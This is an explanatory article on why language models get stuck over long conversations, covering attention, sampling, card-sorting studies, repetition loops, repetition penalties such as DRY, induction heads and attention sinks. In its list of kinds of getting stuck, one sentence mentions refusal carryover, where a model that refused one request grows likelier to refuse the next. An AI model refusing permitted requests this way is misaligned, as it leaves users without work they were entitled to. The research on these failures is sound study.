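# Fixation and perseveration in language models over long conversations

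## What does it mean for a language model to get stuck on something?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to respond with answers. Over a long conversation, they can get stuck. A model may write the same sentence again and again, keep to an answer that new information has made out of date, or return to a subject the user dropped long ago. Neurologists call something like this in people perseveration. Some researchers now also use the word, as a description of behaviour rather than a diagnosis, when a model continues a response, answer or theme after the reason for it has gone.

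Suppose a woman is planning a dinner for eight. She starts by asking the assistant to keep every reply under three sentences, and mentions in passing that her grandmother used to make a lemon tart. She settles on risotto, and the assistant works out the rice, stock and wine for eight people. Then she writes that two guests have cancelled, which the assistant acknowledges. Later she asks where people can park, and the assistant ends its reply by suggesting a lemon tart in her grandmother's honour. When she asks for a shopping list, a dozen messages after the cancellation, the assistant writes five paragraphs, lists rice for eight, and ends by suggesting the tart again.

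The number eight and the tart have outstayed their use. The three-sentence limit, which was meant to last, has vanished.

### How a chat model carries a conversation

Software first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model takes as input all the tokens in its context, which includes any instructions the developer placed at the start (the system prompt), the user's messages, and the model's own earlier replies. It then computes a probability for every possible next token. The software uses a separate rule, called the sampler, to pick one, adds it to the context, and repeats the process, so each new token depends on all the tokens before it.

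Only what is in the context carries over from one message to the next. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless". The University of Cambridge's *Keeping track of information* gives an example in which a programmer sends a follow-up question about "point 1" without the earlier messages, and the model's reply is a request to clarify which point is meant. So the application sends the history again every time, and Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that each reply from a Claude model becomes part of the input for the next turn. On Anthropic's recent models, that includes the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Some services now store the history, but it is still part of the model's input. If a product has a memory feature, it adds saved notes to the same context. Anthropic also lets developers write earlier replies on the model's behalf, and the model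 continues from them as if they were its own.

A language model uses attention to weigh earlier tokens when it computes the next one. A model has many attention heads, and each head gives every token up to the current one a score. The score measures how well a list of numbers for that token (its key) matches a list for the current position (the query). The softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to one by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. UMass Amherst course notes describe the head's output as the sum of the tokens' contents, each multiplied by its weight. For example, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth token with a score of 2 lowers the first token's weight to 0.40, although its score has not changed.

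The sampler can also turn a mild preference for an outdated number into a near-certainty without any change in the model. Suppose the model has written "Risotto rice for" and gives "eight" a probability of 0.6, "six" 0.3 and "ten" 0.1. A greedy sampler always takes the most likely token, so it picks "eight" every time. Other samplers draw at random, after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened the probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while 0.5 raises "eight" to 0.78 and 2 lowers it to 0.47. Top-p sampling removes the least likely tokens. With *p* at 0.9, the sampler keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.9, so here it keeps "eight" and "six" and never writes "ten". Course slides by Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) explain that sharply peaked probabilities give repetitive text and flat ones give incoherent text.

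The probabilities come from training. Developers first train a model to predict vast amounts of text. Then, in post-training, they turn it into an assistant, for instance with example dialogues and with rewards for answers that people or automatic checks rate well. An ordinary chat does not continue this training, so the dinner conversation leaves the model unchanged, and deleting the conversation deletes everything the model had "learned" about the guests.

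### Perseveration in patients

The clinical term "perseveration" dates from 1895. Clinicians still disagree about how to classify it, according to the review *We Move or Are We Moved?*, but a common division, described in *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, has three kinds. Continuous perseveration is prolonging a behaviour without a break, as when a patient asked to draw one loop draws a whole row of them. Recurrent perseveration is unintentionally repeating an earlier response when presented with a new stimulus, as when a patient who has just named a key sees a comb and calls it a key. Stuck-in-set perseveration is keeping to a category or way of thinking after it no longer fits. Neurologists associate continuous perseveration with damage to the basal ganglia, recurrent perseveration with damage to the rear of the left hemisphere, and stuck-in-set perseveration with damage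 to the frontal lobes.

The analogy with patients is useful for models in two ways. First, it makes repetition a fault only once the reason for it has gone. A model that writes "rice for eight" while eight guests are coming is correct. Second, behaviours that look alike in patients can come from different injuries, which is a reason not to assume a single cause in models.

The clinical comparison fails in other respects. A model's earlier answer is text in its context, so an experimenter can delete it, reword it or insert one the model never gave, whereas no examiner can remove an earlier answer from a patient's brain. The essay *Perseveration happens!* (2007) describes patients with aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain damage, who consciously intend the right word but involuntarily produce the wrong one. A model's output alone is no reason to think that it intended something else.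 A model that repeats itself isn't necessarily damaged, either. Building on what the context already contains is most of what makes a chat assistant useful, but it sometimes goes on too long. The clinical scheme also has no category for the vanished three-sentence limit.

### What the card-sorting tests found

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test is a standard neurological test for stuck-in-set perseveration. The person matches each new card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, and hears only "right" or "wrong". Once the person has learned the rule, the examiner changes it without notice. *The future of neuropsychology is digital, theory-driven, and Bayesian* explains that a perseverative error is a choice that follows the old rule after the change, and that clinicians take a high rate of these errors as a sign of difficulty in switching.

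*Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 30 healthy volunteers on a 64-card version of the test. The rule changed after ten correct matches in a row. The models saw the cards either as images or as descriptions, and either answered at once or reasoned in writing first. Each model took the test ten times in each of these four conditions. The table gives the range of the three models' averages.

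| Condition | Rules completed | Old-rule errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, immediate answer | 0.1–0.2 | 1.7–6.2 | 24.5–40.0 |
| Text, immediate answer | 0.3–0.5 | 10.1–15.9 | 22.9–29.9 |
| Images, written reasoning | 2.5–4.8 | 7.2–7.6 | 2.2–12.3 |
| Text, written reasoning | 4.6–5.0 | 6.3–7.6 | 2.0–3.5 |
| Human volunteers | 4.7 | 6.9 | 2.8 |

When the task was presented as text and the models could reason in writing, they switched rules about as well as people. A few old-rule errors are unavoidable, because a model can only discover that the rule has changed by applying the old one and being marked wrong. Without written reasoning, the models failed almost completely, but most of their errors were not perseveration. Other errors outnumbered old-rule errors in every immediate-answer condition. The images condition produced the fewest old-rule errors, since a model has to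 find a rule before it can keep using it. To check that the models were not reproducing a famous test from their training data, Hao and colleagues disguised it as a task about alien planets and got the same pattern.

*A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a less flattering result, though it is more consistent with the previous one than it first appears. It tested six open models from 2024, which answered without written reasoning. The models were right on 27 to 44 percent of cards and applied the old rule on 31 to 50 percent. Random choice among the three rules would match the old one about a third of the time, so only the higher figures suggest that models were stuck on it. It is more telling that longer exposure to a new rule did not help and that accuracy fell as the dialogue grew.

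Hao and colleagues tested three models released in May and June 2024, which their makers have long since replaced. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) tested ten later models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 11 people for comparison. The models did best on card sorting, one of three tests, and the leading models reached or passed the human range on the text version. The weaker models still failed the image version, and most of their errors came after they had found the right rule. They either drifted from it or went back to a rule that the feedback had ruled out.

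The newest test uses software tools instead of cards. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave four models a long scheduling job as agents, which call tools on their own. Three groups of tools did the same work, but only one group functioned at a time, and the working group could change without warning at set points in a 90-turn session. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to settle on one group early and often stayed with it even if it was the wrong one. GPT-5.5 usually kept calling the working group but also called the others, so it finished most tasks but scored only 0.14 on Ye's accuracy measure, which multiplies together the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change point. Ye then added an instruction to reuse whatever had worked last and to switch after a failure. GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose from 0.38 to 0.74, while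 the scores of MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite barely changed.

A line of instruction was therefore largely enough to get GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to switch rules. Such models may still get stuck in conversation. Card sorting and tool calls provide clear feedback after every move, but the woman with the risotto mentions the cancellation once, the conversation moves on, and nobody corrects the next mention of eight guests.

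### Holding on and letting go

At least six things go by the name of getting stuck, or look like its opposite, and it helps to keep them apart.

- In a verbatim loop the same span of text recurs word for word, often until the model hits its length limit.
- Carryover is the repetition of a kind of behaviour, whatever the wording: a model that refused one request becomes likelier to refuse the next.
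- A model can adhere to an early answer, as with the rice for eight. Inertia is the broader tendency to imitate or build on its own earlier replies, even wrong or outdated ones.
- Old topics can leak into new ones, as the tart leaked into the parking.
- In persona drift the model moves away from the character or instructions it began with. The lost three-sentence limit is a small case.
- Some themes recur though neither the user nor the system prompt raised them, and the likeliest place to look for their source is training.

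*Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) argues that different mechanisms can sustain even the simplest of these, word-for-word repetition. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), looping eased as models grew and their training data improved, then came back with models that reason at length. Models can also become repetitive without a human user. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models answered each other from a seed sentence, with no system prompt, and many of the conversations turned repetitive after some steps. The replies were very short, at most 50 tokens, which may have contributed.

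Language models seem both to stay influenced by old information for too long and to lose it too soon. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys evidence that earlier information disrupts a model's retrieval of newer updates far more than it does in people, and that early input biases later reasoning towards it. Yet Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall decline as the context grows, which is called context rot. This is puzzling because, if old text has such a strong influence, we wouldn't expect the oldest instruction in the conversation to be the one that gets lost.

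Attention could in principle produce both. If the three-sentence limit scores 2 and ten tokens about the eight guests score 1 each, the limit receives only 0.21 of the weight despite having the highest score, because the other ten tokens share the rest. On this account, the model keeps returning to "eight" because it appears throughout the transcript, and loses track of the limit because it appears only once. This example shows that the effect is possible, but isn't evidence that it happens. A trained model might give the limit a score of 6, and the limit would then receive 0.94 of the weight however old it was. The account also fits the tart less well, since the woman mentioned it only once, though the assistant had repeated it in its reply about parking.

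## Why do models repeat the same text, and why can they not stop?

In 2020, Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to a fault they called text degeneration, in which language models write bland, repetitive text when the software keeps picking the most likely tokens. They introduced top-p sampling as a remedy. Two years later, Xu and colleagues measured how the model becomes more likely to write a sentence again the more often it has already appeared. This effect, which they called self-reinforcement, makes repetition hard to stop. The problem faded for a while, then came back with reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

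Repetition still affects recent models. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B repeated itself in two of ten attempts at a long task in Chinese, but in none of a separate set of three. The two results are compatible, since a fault that occurs one time in five would not appear in three attempts about half the time. Counting only outright loops and repeated whole sentences gave a rate of 4 to 6 percent.

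A model gets stuck in a verbatim loop when it starts repeating itself and then fails to stop. These two failures have different causes, and fixing one may not fix the other.

### How a loop starts

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Charilaos Pipis and colleagues studied how loops start. They gave nine open reasoning models problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and collected 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token span at least 20 times. They chose this strict test because a looser one, ten tokens appearing ten times, mostly caught sound reasoning that repeated the same algebraic expression.

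Every model looped at low temperature. With greedy sampling, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76 percent of its answers, and one with 32 billion looped in 37 percent. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) found a similar trend in how often models went back to a line of reasoning they had already found to be wrong. This happened in 83 percent of failed attempts at AIME problems by a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 44 percent of those by a 14-billion-parameter model. Top-p sampling lowered these figures to 48 and 28 percent.

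Pipis and colleagues base their main argument on a comparison between a small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, and the larger model that wrote its training text, QwQ-32B. Training a student model on a teacher's output in this way is called distillation. The student looped in 30 percent of its greedy answers and the teacher in 4 percent. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so the extra loops must come from errors in learning. Loops were also more common on harder problems. The student looped on 51 percent of answers to the hardest problems and 13 percent of answers to the easiest. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception, because they often found the answer and then looped while stating it, which happened more on easy problems.

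How does an error in learning become a loop? One route is a kind of hedging. Imagine *n* equally common situations that the student cannot tell apart, each with its own correct next step. In every situation the teacher takes the correct step with probability 1 − *p*, and otherwise does something easy that fits anywhere, such as restating the problem. Training pushes the student to give high probability to whatever the teacher wrote. If the student gives the easy step probability *q*₀ and the *n* hard steps *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, its average error is

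−*p* log *q*₀ − ((1 − *p*)/*n*) × (log *q*₁ + … + log *q*ₙ).

This is smallest when *q*₀ equals *p* and each hard step gets (1 − *p*)/*n*. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, the easy step gets 0.3 and each hard step gets 0.14. The student still gives moving forward a total probability of 0.7, like its teacher, but splits it over five steps, each less likely than the easy one. A greedy sampler therefore restates the problem, which brings the model back to the same decision, and the sampler restates the problem again. Three situations are enough for this to happen, since 0.7 divided by three is about 0.23, which is less than 0.3.

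Pipis and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial mazes to see whether a real network behaves this way. Each maze had a start, a junction and five corridors, with the goal at the end of one. The training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. With a greedy sampler, the trained model often bounced between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5 percent of mazes, compared with 20 percent for picking a corridor at random. The looping disappeared when the corridors were shorter and the right one was easier to learn.

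Something similar happened on a contest problem about sorting letters into two-letter words, where OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating that each word is a sorted pair. The researchers cut its text off where the final loop began and had both the student and the teacher continue from there. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, but none of the teacher's did. When they sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7, GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's and one of the student's contained a useful idea.

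Loops can also start where no step is hard to learn. In another maze task, the training walks took corridors at random and returned to the start after each dead end. A perfectly trained model would give each corridor a probability of 0.2. The actual model's probabilities were slightly off, perhaps 0.25 for one corridor and 0.15 for another, and it usually gave the same corridor the highest probability each time it returned to the junction. Greedy sampling always picks the most probable option, so the model visited that corridor about 12 times per maze and reached the goal in 44 percent of mazes.

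The model's preference came partly from what it had learned, not just from copying its own earlier choice. The corridor it ranked second also stayed the same across 60 percent of consecutive visits, although a greedy sampler never picks the second-ranked option. Pipis and colleagues liken this to a reasoning model that makes a mistake, notices a contradiction, starts again and makes the same mistake.

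Developers usually recommend a higher temperature to prevent looping, but how well that works depends on the size of the error. In the maze with the slight lean, every temperature above zero that Pipis and colleagues tried raised success to about 99 percent, and at a temperature of 1 the walks were as short as the teacher's. Hedging is a larger error. In a version of the first maze whose training walks sometimes explored wrong corridors, the model took 67 steps on average at a temperature of 1, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. It looped less but still gave too little probability to the correct corridor, which is why they call temperature a stopgap. Better training examples did more for the slight lean, and greedy looping vanished when the training walks favoured corridors they had not yet visited. No one has yet tried the equivalent on the long reasoning texts of a commercial model,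 where the counterpart of an unvisited corridor is much harder to define.

### Loops of meaning

A reasoning model often repeats its ideas in new words before it repeats a sentence word for word. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) grouped a 14-billion-parameter model's sentences by their activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. The model was cycling through the same few groups, in different wording, well before the verbatim loop began. Many of these sentences began with "But" or "Wait", as the model retried a problem it couldn't solve.

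To provoke loops, Duan and colleagues assembled 700 problems, including long division, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. Some answers repeated digits and others repeated statements. Digit loops appeared in every type of model, partly because a correct calculation can contain long runs of repeated digits, which then fill the recent context. Statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produced them in 45 percent of its answers, compared with under 1 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, both since replaced by newer models, looped on about 5 percent of the problems when reasoning, almost always repeating digits.

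Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues' finding that larger models loop less. Both may be right, because the effect of size seems to depend on the type of loop. In Duan and colleagues' figures for the Qwen3 family, statement loops fell from 10 percent of answers at 8 billion parameters to 4 percent at 32 billion, while digit loops rose from 19 to 26 percent, so the total barely changed. Contest mathematics mainly provokes statement loops, so in a study based on it, looping would decline with size.

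A model's circling can often be detected before it starts repeating text verbatim. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to score each sentence by how closely its activations resembled those of a loop. They subtracted a reference value from each score and kept a running total that could not drop below zero. An alarm went off if the total stayed high. Across eight models, the alarm caught between 64 and 76 percent of statement loops, on average 37 to 51 sentences before the verbatim repetition. It also went off in 24 to 34 percent of answers that never looped, so software that stopped the model at every alarm would interrupt a lot of sound reasoning.

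*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) distinguishes verbatim loops from excessive reflection, in which a model can use up its token budget without repeating the same text exactly. It argues that no single remedy is likely to work for both.

### Why a loop keeps going

Once the wording repeats, each repetition makes the next more likely, an effect called self-reinforcement. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) tested this by giving a model a text that repeated the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place" again and again, and recording the probability of each next token. The probabilities quickly rose to nearly 1.

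Pipis and colleagues traced one possible source of this effect. They added walks that only looped to their maze model's training data, at a rate of one in a thousand. The model still began walks much as before, but once it had gone round a loop a few times, the probability of going round again rose towards 1, because only the looping walks in the training data had repeated like that. Without the added walks, the probability stayed roughly flat. Ordinary training text contains some repetitive passages, so a language model could learn to do the same from them.

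A context full of repetition can also make a model loop, even if the model would not have produced that repetition itself. On another contest problem, Pipis and colleagues gave the teacher, QwQ-32B, the student's text up to the point where its final loop had started. The student had already gone in circles many times by then, and this time all of the teacher's greedy continuations got stuck too.

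Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, study when a model that is already in a loop can still get out. Suppose a model has written the same ten-token sentence several times. While it stays in the loop, its context is always the earlier text, some number of copies, and the beginning of the next copy. This context is known in advance, so each token that would continue the loop has a definite probability of being sampled. The product of these probabilities over the ten tokens is *Q*, the probability of one more complete copy, and the product of the *Q*s of successive copies is the probability that the loop continues through all of them. Chen and Wang can compute this for any sampler from a single pass through the model, without waiting for a loop to occur.

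If each of the ten tokens has a probability of 0.99, then *Q* is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 0.90. A sampler that draws from the full set of probabilities will write an average of *Q*/(1 − *Q*), or about nine, more copies before it writes something else.

With top-p sampling at 0.9, the same loop never ends. At each position, the loop token's probability alone reaches 0.9, so the sampler discards every other token and *Q* becomes exactly 1. Chen and Wang prove that, for any threshold above one half, the loop token becomes certain at a position exactly when its probability reaches the threshold. The loop can therefore end if even one of its tokens is below the threshold. If one of the ten has a probability of 0.85, the sampler has to keep at least one alternative, and the loop will last at most about 17 more copies on average.

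Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced to reduce repetition, can therefore make a loop permanent. A lower temperature makes this more likely. If the software applies a temperature of 0.7 before top-p, a token needs an initial probability of only about 0.82 to exclude every other token at its position.

Self-reinforcement pushes real models past these thresholds. Chen and Wang fed sentences repeated up to 200 times to eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Depending on the model, half of the sentences had every token at a probability of 0.9 or above after 5 to 71 repetitions. With top-p set to 0.9, between 71 and 100 percent of the repeated passages became locked. Without top-p, none locked, but escape could be very unlikely. After 200 repetitions, the typical chance of escape per copy was about one in ten for Llama-3.2-3B and one in 6,000 for Qwen3-8B.

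Another result in the same paper shows that locks are only part of the problem. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B for 360 lists, tables and similar outputs at a temperature of 0.6. With the recommended sampler, 59 of them looped until they hit the 3,000-token limit. Locks are impossible without top-p or another cut-off, but 53 outputs still looped to the limit when all cut-offs were removed. The model could have escaped these loops, but the chance was so small that it reached the limit first. At a temperature of 1, the number of loops fell to 24.

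The models looped much more often in structured text than in prose. Qwen3-4B looped in 21 percent of its structured outputs and none of its prose, and Llama-3.1-8B looped in 16 percent of its structured outputs and 7 percent of its prose. An assistant helping to plan a dinner would run little risk of looping while discussing parking, but more while writing the shopping list, because every line has the same form as the last.

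### Penalties and what they cost

The usual remedy is to make the sampler penalise repetition. The model computes a raw score for every candidate token, and the sampler subtracts a penalty from the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

A presence penalty subtracts the same amount from a token's score however often the token has appeared. Suppose the loop token has a probability of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, and the penalty affects none of the alternatives. A penalty of 1 divides the odds by 2.72, which lowers the probability to 0.97. A penalty of 2 lowers it to 0.93, but the position is still locked under top-p at 0.9 because the loop token alone exceeds the threshold. A penalty of 3 lowers it to 0.83, so other tokens can be sampled. But if the loop has already raised the probability to 0.999, a penalty of 3 only lowers it to 0.98,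 and the position stays locked. Any penalty with a fixed maximum has this weakness. In ten of the eleven models, a presence penalty of 1 left at least 77 percent of the repeated passages locked.

A frequency penalty lowers a token's score a little more for each earlier appearance, so it will eventually grow large enough to break a loop. When Chen and Wang applied it to the whole context, no passage was still locked in repetition at the end. Some software counts only the last 64 tokens, which caps the penalty. But counting more tokens also penalizes words and symbols that any text needs to reuse. With a small frequency penalty over 4,096 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B produced 43 percent of the list items that prompts asked for, down from 66 percent.

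Strong penalties can damage even simple phrases. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) tested a repetition penalty, which scales scores instead of subtracting from them. At a high setting, a model that had already used the phrase "I cannot help with that" wrote "I cannot help with thus". Raising the penalty stops loops but damages formatting and fluency, a trade-off that *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) calls uncomfortable.

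DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself") is meant to avoid that trade-off. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann proposed it in 2024, and several popular programs for running open models now include it. It ignores single repeated words and penalises a token only if it would extend a verbatim match with earlier text. The penalty grows exponentially with the length of the match. By default it is 0.8 × 1.75^(*M* − 2) for a match of *M* tokens, or 0.8 for two tokens, 4.3 for five and 70 for ten. To protect formatting, DRY stops counting at a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, and it never penalises those symbols.

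Chen and Wang show that this exception can make DRY too weak to stop a loop. If the longest stretch between two such symbols is six tokens, no match can be longer than five, so the penalty can never exceed 4.3, however often the text repeats. Most loops occur in lists, dialogue and data files, which consist largely of short stretches like this. Chen and Wang inserted colons into repeated sentences at regular intervals. Of the passages that had locked without DRY, 61 percent stayed locked with it when there was a colon every six tokens, and 0.2 percent when there was one every eight. When they used semicolons, which DRY treats as ordinary text, none stayed locked. In free writing by six models, all 199 loops that occurred despite DRY had stretches of seven tokens or fewer.

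The proposed fix counts repetitions as well as measuring their length. A new term searches the last 4,096 tokens for earlier places where the same 24 tokens were followed by the same next token. Its penalty triples with each match, whatever symbols lie in between. The term can work alongside DRY's length rule or replace it. The table covers 1,800 structured outputs from five models, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems), and 320 attempts by Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to repeat a text exactly at the user's request.

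| Sampler | Outputs with a loop | Loops that reached the limit | Maths accuracy | Successful copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 348 | 319 | 83.0% | 246 of 320 |
| With DRY | 167 | 150 | 68.8% | 46 of 320 |
| With DRY and the count term | 34 | 0 | 69.4% | 28 of 320 |
| With the count term only | 92 | 1 | 83.2% | 138 of 320 |

DRY's length rule hurts performance on mathematics because a derivation has to reuse its own expressions. On one problem, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) and then gave its final answer as (a + 5)(a + 2). Across two models and two benchmarks, DRY lowered scores by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. Weidmann and colleagues had earlier found almost no loss with the much larger Llama-3-70B on easier problems, so the size of the loss probably depends on the model and the task.

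The count term alone seems the better choice for reasoning, but it still causes errors in nearly half of the copying that the model would otherwise get right. A sampler can detect that text is repeating but not whether the user wanted it to, which is what distinguishes perseveration from other repetition.

### What happens inside the network

Researchers usually attribute self-reinforcement to induction heads, which are attention heads that copy earlier text. When the current token has appeared before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and makes that token more likely to come next. If "lemon tart" is in the context and the model has just written "lemon", the head attends to "tart".

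Each further copy gives such a head another place to copy from. Suppose the head gives a score of 5 to every token that followed an earlier match and 0 to everything else, and the context holds 1,000 tokens of ordinary text. After one copy of a ten-token sentence, the single matching token gets 13 percent of the head's attention. After five copies, the matching tokens together get 42 percent, and after 20 copies they get 72 percent. The scores are invented, but they illustrate how each copy could make further copying more likely without any change in the model.

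Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, compared this kind of copying with human memory. They showed 100 people passages of 40 to 100 words from spoken stories, one word at a time, and repeated each passage up to three times without a break. At intervals, they asked people to predict the next word. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, did the same task. For one passage, the correlation between the model's accuracy on each word and people's fell from 0.87 on the first showing to 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. People improved a little each time, while the model was almost perfect after a single showing.

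A model can loop because it copies so well. In GPT-2 Small, the induction pattern appeared abruptly in the sixth of twelve layers. Vaidya and colleagues changed that layer so that its attention faded with distance, as human memory does. The model's predictions on repeated passages moved closer to people's, with 40 percent less error on prompts held out from the fitting. GPT-2 dates from 2019, but Chen and Wang found something similar in newer models, where the probability of a typical token in a repeated sentence passed 0.9 after one repetition.

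Attention probably explains only part of this repetition. A transformer also has layers of simple units called neurons between its attention layers, and Hiraoka and Inui (2025) identified some that specialise in repetition. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* divides verbatim loops into tight loops, in which a model repeats one short phrase until it reaches its token limit, and soft loops, in which it continues a numbered list but gives the same answer for several entries.

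The clearest evidence that a model's own repeated text sustains the loop comes from removing that text. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some attention heads lock onto the last stretch of a repeating text. Duan and colleagues report a similar pattern in which attention concentrates on the very first and most recent tokens, so a loop soon fills most of what the model attends to. When the output becomes repetitive and the top token's probability stays high, the LoopGuard method deletes the repeated stretch from the cache, which stores the keys and contents of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The method keeps the first 32 tokens, a small sample of the older text and part of the recent text that was not looping.

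Xu and colleagues tested LoopGuard on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, using greedy decoding and prompts designed to cause loops. LoopGuard reduced the share of outputs that looped from 93.5–100 percent to 1.3–2.7 percent, and it did not reduce accuracy on an ordinary question-answering test. When the software pruned the cache constantly instead of waiting for a loop, about 80 percent of outputs still looped, so pruning without regard to loops is not enough.

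The paper also claims, less convincingly, that the cache stabilises loops. A complete cache only saves computation, since the model would compute the same probabilities without it. The claim is stronger for systems that save memory by discarding tokens that receive little attention. During a loop, these systems discard the varied older text and keep the repetition, and in the tests they looped slightly more than systems with a complete cache.

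LoopGuard intervened an average of 4.8 times per output. Deleting the repeated text ended each loop, but the models evidently kept entering new ones, since neither the learning errors nor the prompts that led to the loops had changed.

### Is the cause in the data or the network?

Researchers have an older disagreement about whether repetition ultimately comes from language itself or from the trained network. Fu and colleagues (2021) attributed it to the statistics of language, because some words follow so many others that a model keeps returning to them. Li and colleagues (2023) trained copies of GPT-2 on more and less repetitive text and found that repetitive data produced repetitive models. When they stopped a model from attending to repeated words during training, it repeated itself less. Other researchers attribute repetition to the trained network, particularly its copying circuits.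 The two accounts overlap, since Hernandez and colleagues (2022) found that repeated training data particularly damages induction heads, which are a type of copying circuit.

If training data alone determined whether a model gets stuck repeating itself, different models trained on the same text should behave alike. Vera Zúñiga (2026) checked this with 17 existing models in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*. The test gives a model two random tokens, adds the most likely next token, and then repeats the step using only the latest two. Many of these chains eventually reach a token whose most likely successor is itself, and they stay there. Vera Zúñiga ran 96 chains per model and called a model a funnel if at least 30 percent of them got stuck this way and at least 30 percent ended at the same token. Eight of the 17 models were funnels.

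Several of the models were trained on the same dataset, The Pile. Among them, Pythia-160M got stuck in 43 percent of its chains, while GPT-Neo-125M, a model of almost the same size, got stuck in 5 percent. The difference persisted in larger models. All four Pythia models tested were funnels, but none of the three GPT-Neo models was. Chains in both families tended to reach the line break. Pythia's chains stayed there, but in the largest GPT-Neo model, 59 percent of chains ended at the line break and only 4 percent of all chains got stuck anywhere.

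The census is narrow in scope, as Vera Zúñiga acknowledges. It gives each model only two tokens of context, while a chat assistant may have a long conversation in its context. When the test used the last 16 tokens, the fixed points disappeared in four of the six models checked. Pythia and GPT-Neo also differ in more than their architecture, including their training, so the census cannot identify why one gets stuck and the other doesn't. A comparison of existing models also cannot overturn an experiment like Li and colleagues', which changed the data and observed the result.

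The census does rule out, at least for this simple test, the idea that training data and model size together determine the outcome. This finding fits the maze experiments better than either side of the dispute does alone. In those experiments, the model learned the habit of going back to the start from its training walks, but it got stuck only when it also failed to learn which corridor was right.

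## Do attention sinks make a model fixate on the start of a conversation?

Language models give much of their attention to the first token they read. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) cite a measurement by Qiu and colleagues (2025), who found that a model with 15 billion parameters gave the first token 46.7 percent of its attention on average, and 83 percent in one layer. Researchers call this token an attention sink because it receives a lot of attention but contributes little content.

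These figures are not good evidence that models fixate on how a conversation began, and they may not explain why the assistant in the dinner example still shops for eight. The first token is usually a marker that the software places before the conversation, and it is the same whatever the user writes. Attention weight also only sets how much of a token's content a head takes, and this token has almost none.

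### Weight without content

Softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one, even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. For example, a head that links closing brackets to their opening brackets has nothing to link in a sentence without brackets. If it spread its weight evenly, it would add a mixture of irrelevant words to the model's calculations. Training tends to make the head put the spare weight on a token whose content is close to zero, which does less harm.

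Researchers call this content the token's value vector. It is a long list of numbers, but one number per token is enough to show the effect. Suppose a head attends to three tokens with values of 0.05, 4 and 2, using weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Its output is 0.04 + 0.60 + 0.10, or 0.74. The first token has 80 percent of the weight but supplies only about 5 percent of the output.

The sink still affects the result. Without it, the other two tokens would share all the weight in the same proportion, 0.75 and 0.25, and the output would be 3.5. The sink reduces the head's output to about a fifth of that, but carries almost no information about the first token.

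Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that in Llama 3 8B, the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens, while its keys match almost any query. In a small model they trained, 18 percent of heads had a sink on the first token, meaning they gave it more than 30 percent of their attention on average. They then trained a version in which every head had an extra slot with a learned key and a value of zero. In that version, 73 percent of heads had a sink on the slot, none had one on the first token, and the model predicted text just as well. When they gave the slot a large value instead, the sink moved back to the first token, where the spare attention disturbed the output less.

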